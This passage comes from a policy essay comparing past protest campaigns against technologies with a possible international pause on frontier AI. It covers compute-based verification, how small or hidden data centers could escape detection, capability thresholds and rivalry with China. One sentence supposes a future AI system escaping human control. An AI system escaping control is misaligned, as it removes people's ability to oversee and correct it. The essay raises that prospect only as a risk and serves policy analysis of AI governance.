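The Harvard case shows how Harrison reasoned. Researchers planned a trial flight over northern Sweden as a step towards spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people, published a letter opposing it. About a month later, Harvard's advisory committee put the flight on hold. No other explanation fits the timing as well. The British scientists also faced a hostile letter, but they had a patent dispute too, so Harrison gave the protesters less credit.

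Harrison first set the chance of success with protests at 100 percent, which overstates their influence. Harrison corrected the definition after a commenter pointed this out, but that does not by itself correct estimates made under the old definition, so the ranges may still be too high.

The estimate for Kazakhstan could also mislead because it concerns the weapons that the country inherited from the Soviet Union and gave up by 1995, when American money and diplomacy mattered a great deal. The protesters had much more influence on the end of testing at Semipalatinsk, for which Harrison gave no separate figure.

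For both the freeze and the CFC campaign, the estimated range is lower for international rules than for domestic outcomes. This fits the idea that protest mostly affects the early stages of policy, but supports it only weakly, because one person made all the estimates in a few days of reading and may have expected this pattern.

### How AI differs from the earlier technologies

AI changes much faster than anything else in the table. A landmine in 1999 worked much like one in 1992, so the treaty still described the weapon campaigners had set out to ban. Six years ago ChatGPT did not exist. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures of what models can do. If an AI campaign took as long as the quickest treaty, the technology would be very different by the end.

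Speed also affects when a halt has to start. A commenter on Harrison's article observed that people had used nuclear weapons, CFCs and GM crops before restricting them. If a future AI system could escape human control, restricting it after use might be too late. Among the nine cases, only the biologists of 1974 and the campaign against autonomous weapons tried to act mostly in advance, and only the biologists got their halt.

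Most of the earlier technologies had either military or commercial value. AI has a great deal of both, and ordinary people use it too. Harrison counted hundreds of millions of users in 2023, and there are now more than a billion. No campaign in the table asked so many people to accept limits on something they used themselves. Users would lose less if a pause covered only new models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would keep current, safe applications available and halt development of more dangerous ones.

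Software is also easy to copy. Governments destroyed more than 55 million landmines, but they cannot destroy a model once people all over the world have downloaded it. A pause therefore has to take effect before a model is finished. Methods that reduce the cost of training also spread, so each advance that researchers publish lets more people do what the pause forbids.

Other differences should make a pause easier. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and they need huge numbers of expensive chips. Many of their leaders say they fear what they are building. The Atomic Energy Commission spent the 1950s denying that its tests harmed anyone, whereas Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says publicly that the industry should slow down.

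So far this fear has led to small delays. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposes a law that would, among other things, make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much better model to help build the next one. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that continuing the 14-day rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a pause, and he says his estimates are very uncertain. Even a much longer delay would fall far short of what campaigners want.

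### Checking an AI pause

Anyone who wanted to cheat on an AI pause would need a lot of chips, so most verification plans start with computing power. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that data centers are large physical objects, so inspectors can find them more easily than data or algorithms.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) suggests that governments could also track new chips from the factory through the supply chain. According to the paper, ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC manufactures almost all of the advanced processors, and three firms make the special memory that goes with them. The paper also suggests that governments could put inspectors, cameras and sensors in the data centers that receive the chips. If the monitoring failed, inspectors could cut the power.

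Chips that are already hidden are harder to find. The table shows how the signs of a data center weaken as it gets smaller. Sizes are in numbers of Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip. The last column assumes each chip performs about 400 trillion useful operations a second, roughly 40 percent of its rated speed.

| Chips | Power | What gives the site away | Time to perform 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
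| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers that look out of place on a small building | About a month |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Little, since hospitals and supermarkets have similar cooling | Nine or ten months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Almost nothing, as it fits in a 12-meter container | About eight years |

An experiment with satellite images supports the cutoff. Joshua Clymer's program for recognizing data centers found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. In *Is a pause enforceable?*, a summary of their paper, Otto and Koopmanschap (2026) conclude that governments could probably enforce a pause as long as breaking it takes more than about 10,000 of these chips. That figure depends on a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But it also assumes that nobody is trying to hide. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret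 sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Researchers have traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for after a more thorough search.

A site of 10,000 chips may already be enough to matter. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier (凤凰网, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). At the speed in the table, 10,000 chips could perform that many operations in less than ten months. A cheat would also need Anthropic's secret methods, but methods tend to leak or get reinvented.

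The same disclosure raises doubts about where to set the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals for an international agreement that would ban training above thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The highest threshold would have allowed most of Anthropic's 2026 models. McCandlish said a threshold of 10^26 can miss capable models, and since June Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for American rules.

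Regulators might instead limit what models can do, but that is harder to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but warned that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could make its models much more capable while staying within the limit.

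Inspectors also need to know what a data center's chips are doing. A bomb test shakes the ground, but a building full of chips looks the same whether it is answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to check:

- security features inside the chips that record what they do
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
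- sensors that measure things such as power use, to compare with what the operator has declared
- programs that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary spying

Governments could start using the last three fairly soon, though a state that controlled its researchers tightly might defeat them. Many of the technical methods have not yet been built or properly tested. MIRI, a research institute that wants an international halt, adds in its *Summary* (2026) that existing chips may not be secure enough against a determined government. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report, is more optimistic, concluding that checking rules on AI in data centers looks possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. They would have to install special monitoring hardware and build a data center that both sides trusted to analyze the results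 without revealing secrets.

Checking a domestic slowdown would be simpler, because a government can send auditors into its own companies. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) want companies to disclose how much of their computing power goes to research on better models and how much to other work, such as serving customers. They estimate that capping this research at 15 percent of computing power from January 2027 would delay runaway self-improvement by AI systems by about a year. They admit that their basic audit would fail if companies had a strong reason to cheat, but they think extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6 percent.

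Verification of an AI pause is roughly where verification of a nuclear test ban was in 1958. Experts have a plausible plan, but nobody knows whether it would work against a government that wanted to cheat. In 1963 governments settled for banning only the tests they could already detect. The equivalent for AI would be a ban that covered training only in the largest data centers. Such a ban could slow the leading companies, but it would lose force as smaller sites become able to do the same work. Test bans, by contrast, became easier to verify over the decades because seismometers improved while bombs stayed easy to detect.

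### Whether rivalry overrides protest

Many people think that competition between countries makes these cases irrelevant to AI. Harrison quotes and disputes Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, who compares the spread of technology to "one big slime mold slowly rolling toward an inevitable future". Amodei objects to a pause on the more specific ground that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Baker and colleagues describe how this kind of argument has already weakened regulation. Lobbyists told the US Congress that strict rules would give China the lead, and the Chinese government backed away from its own stricter proposals while officials and experts there worried about falling behind.

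Several of the nine cases support this view. Five countries left the landmine treaty because they feared Russia. The United States and Russia have both resisted a treaty on autonomous weapons. The first nuclear testing moratorium collapsed in 1961, during a confrontation over Berlin.

Nuclear weapons are the best evidence that protest can influence policy despite rivalry between states, because few technologies have mattered more to the balance of power. Kazakh miners and activists stopped tests that Moscow wanted. In 1992, Congress set a deadline for ending American tests over the president's objections. Sweden was technically able to build a bomb by the late 1950s but had formally dropped the idea by 1968, after public opinion turned against it and the governing party faced a damaging split. In an article for the Kroc Institute, Cortright says that progress on limiting nuclear arms has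 usually come from protest and organized advocacy. That gives his own movement too much credit, but it is hard to deny that protest sometimes mattered.

The governments in these cases usually gave up little that would have helped them against their rivals. The superpowers moved their tests underground. The Soviet Union no longer existed when Congress voted in 1992. Many Swedish politicians already doubted that a few bombs would deter anyone and thought they might draw the country into a war. None of these governments gave up something it expected to decide the contest. President Trump and others believe that superintelligence would decide it, so the nuclear record is only partly reassuring. It shows that rivals can restrain themselves, but mostly when doing so leaves the balance between them roughly unchanged.

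A pause that both sides joined could meet that condition, but one side would have to go first. Lifland wants the United States to pause research on more capable AI right away, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown. Under this plan, if China insisted on racing, the United States would resume as slowly as it safely could. Going first has had mixed results in nuclear testing. The United States followed the Soviet testing halts of 1958 and 1991 with halts of its own, but did not follow the one of 1985.

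Stopping first would be riskier with AI than it was with nuclear testing, because a country that stops improving its AI may lose its lead, whereas one that stopped testing bombs still had those it had built. Lifland himself thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. That is a good reason to treat one country's pause as an opening offer with a time limit. A crisis could make the other side more willing to accept it. Baker and colleagues note that the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 both led to fairly quick cooperation, even between rivals.
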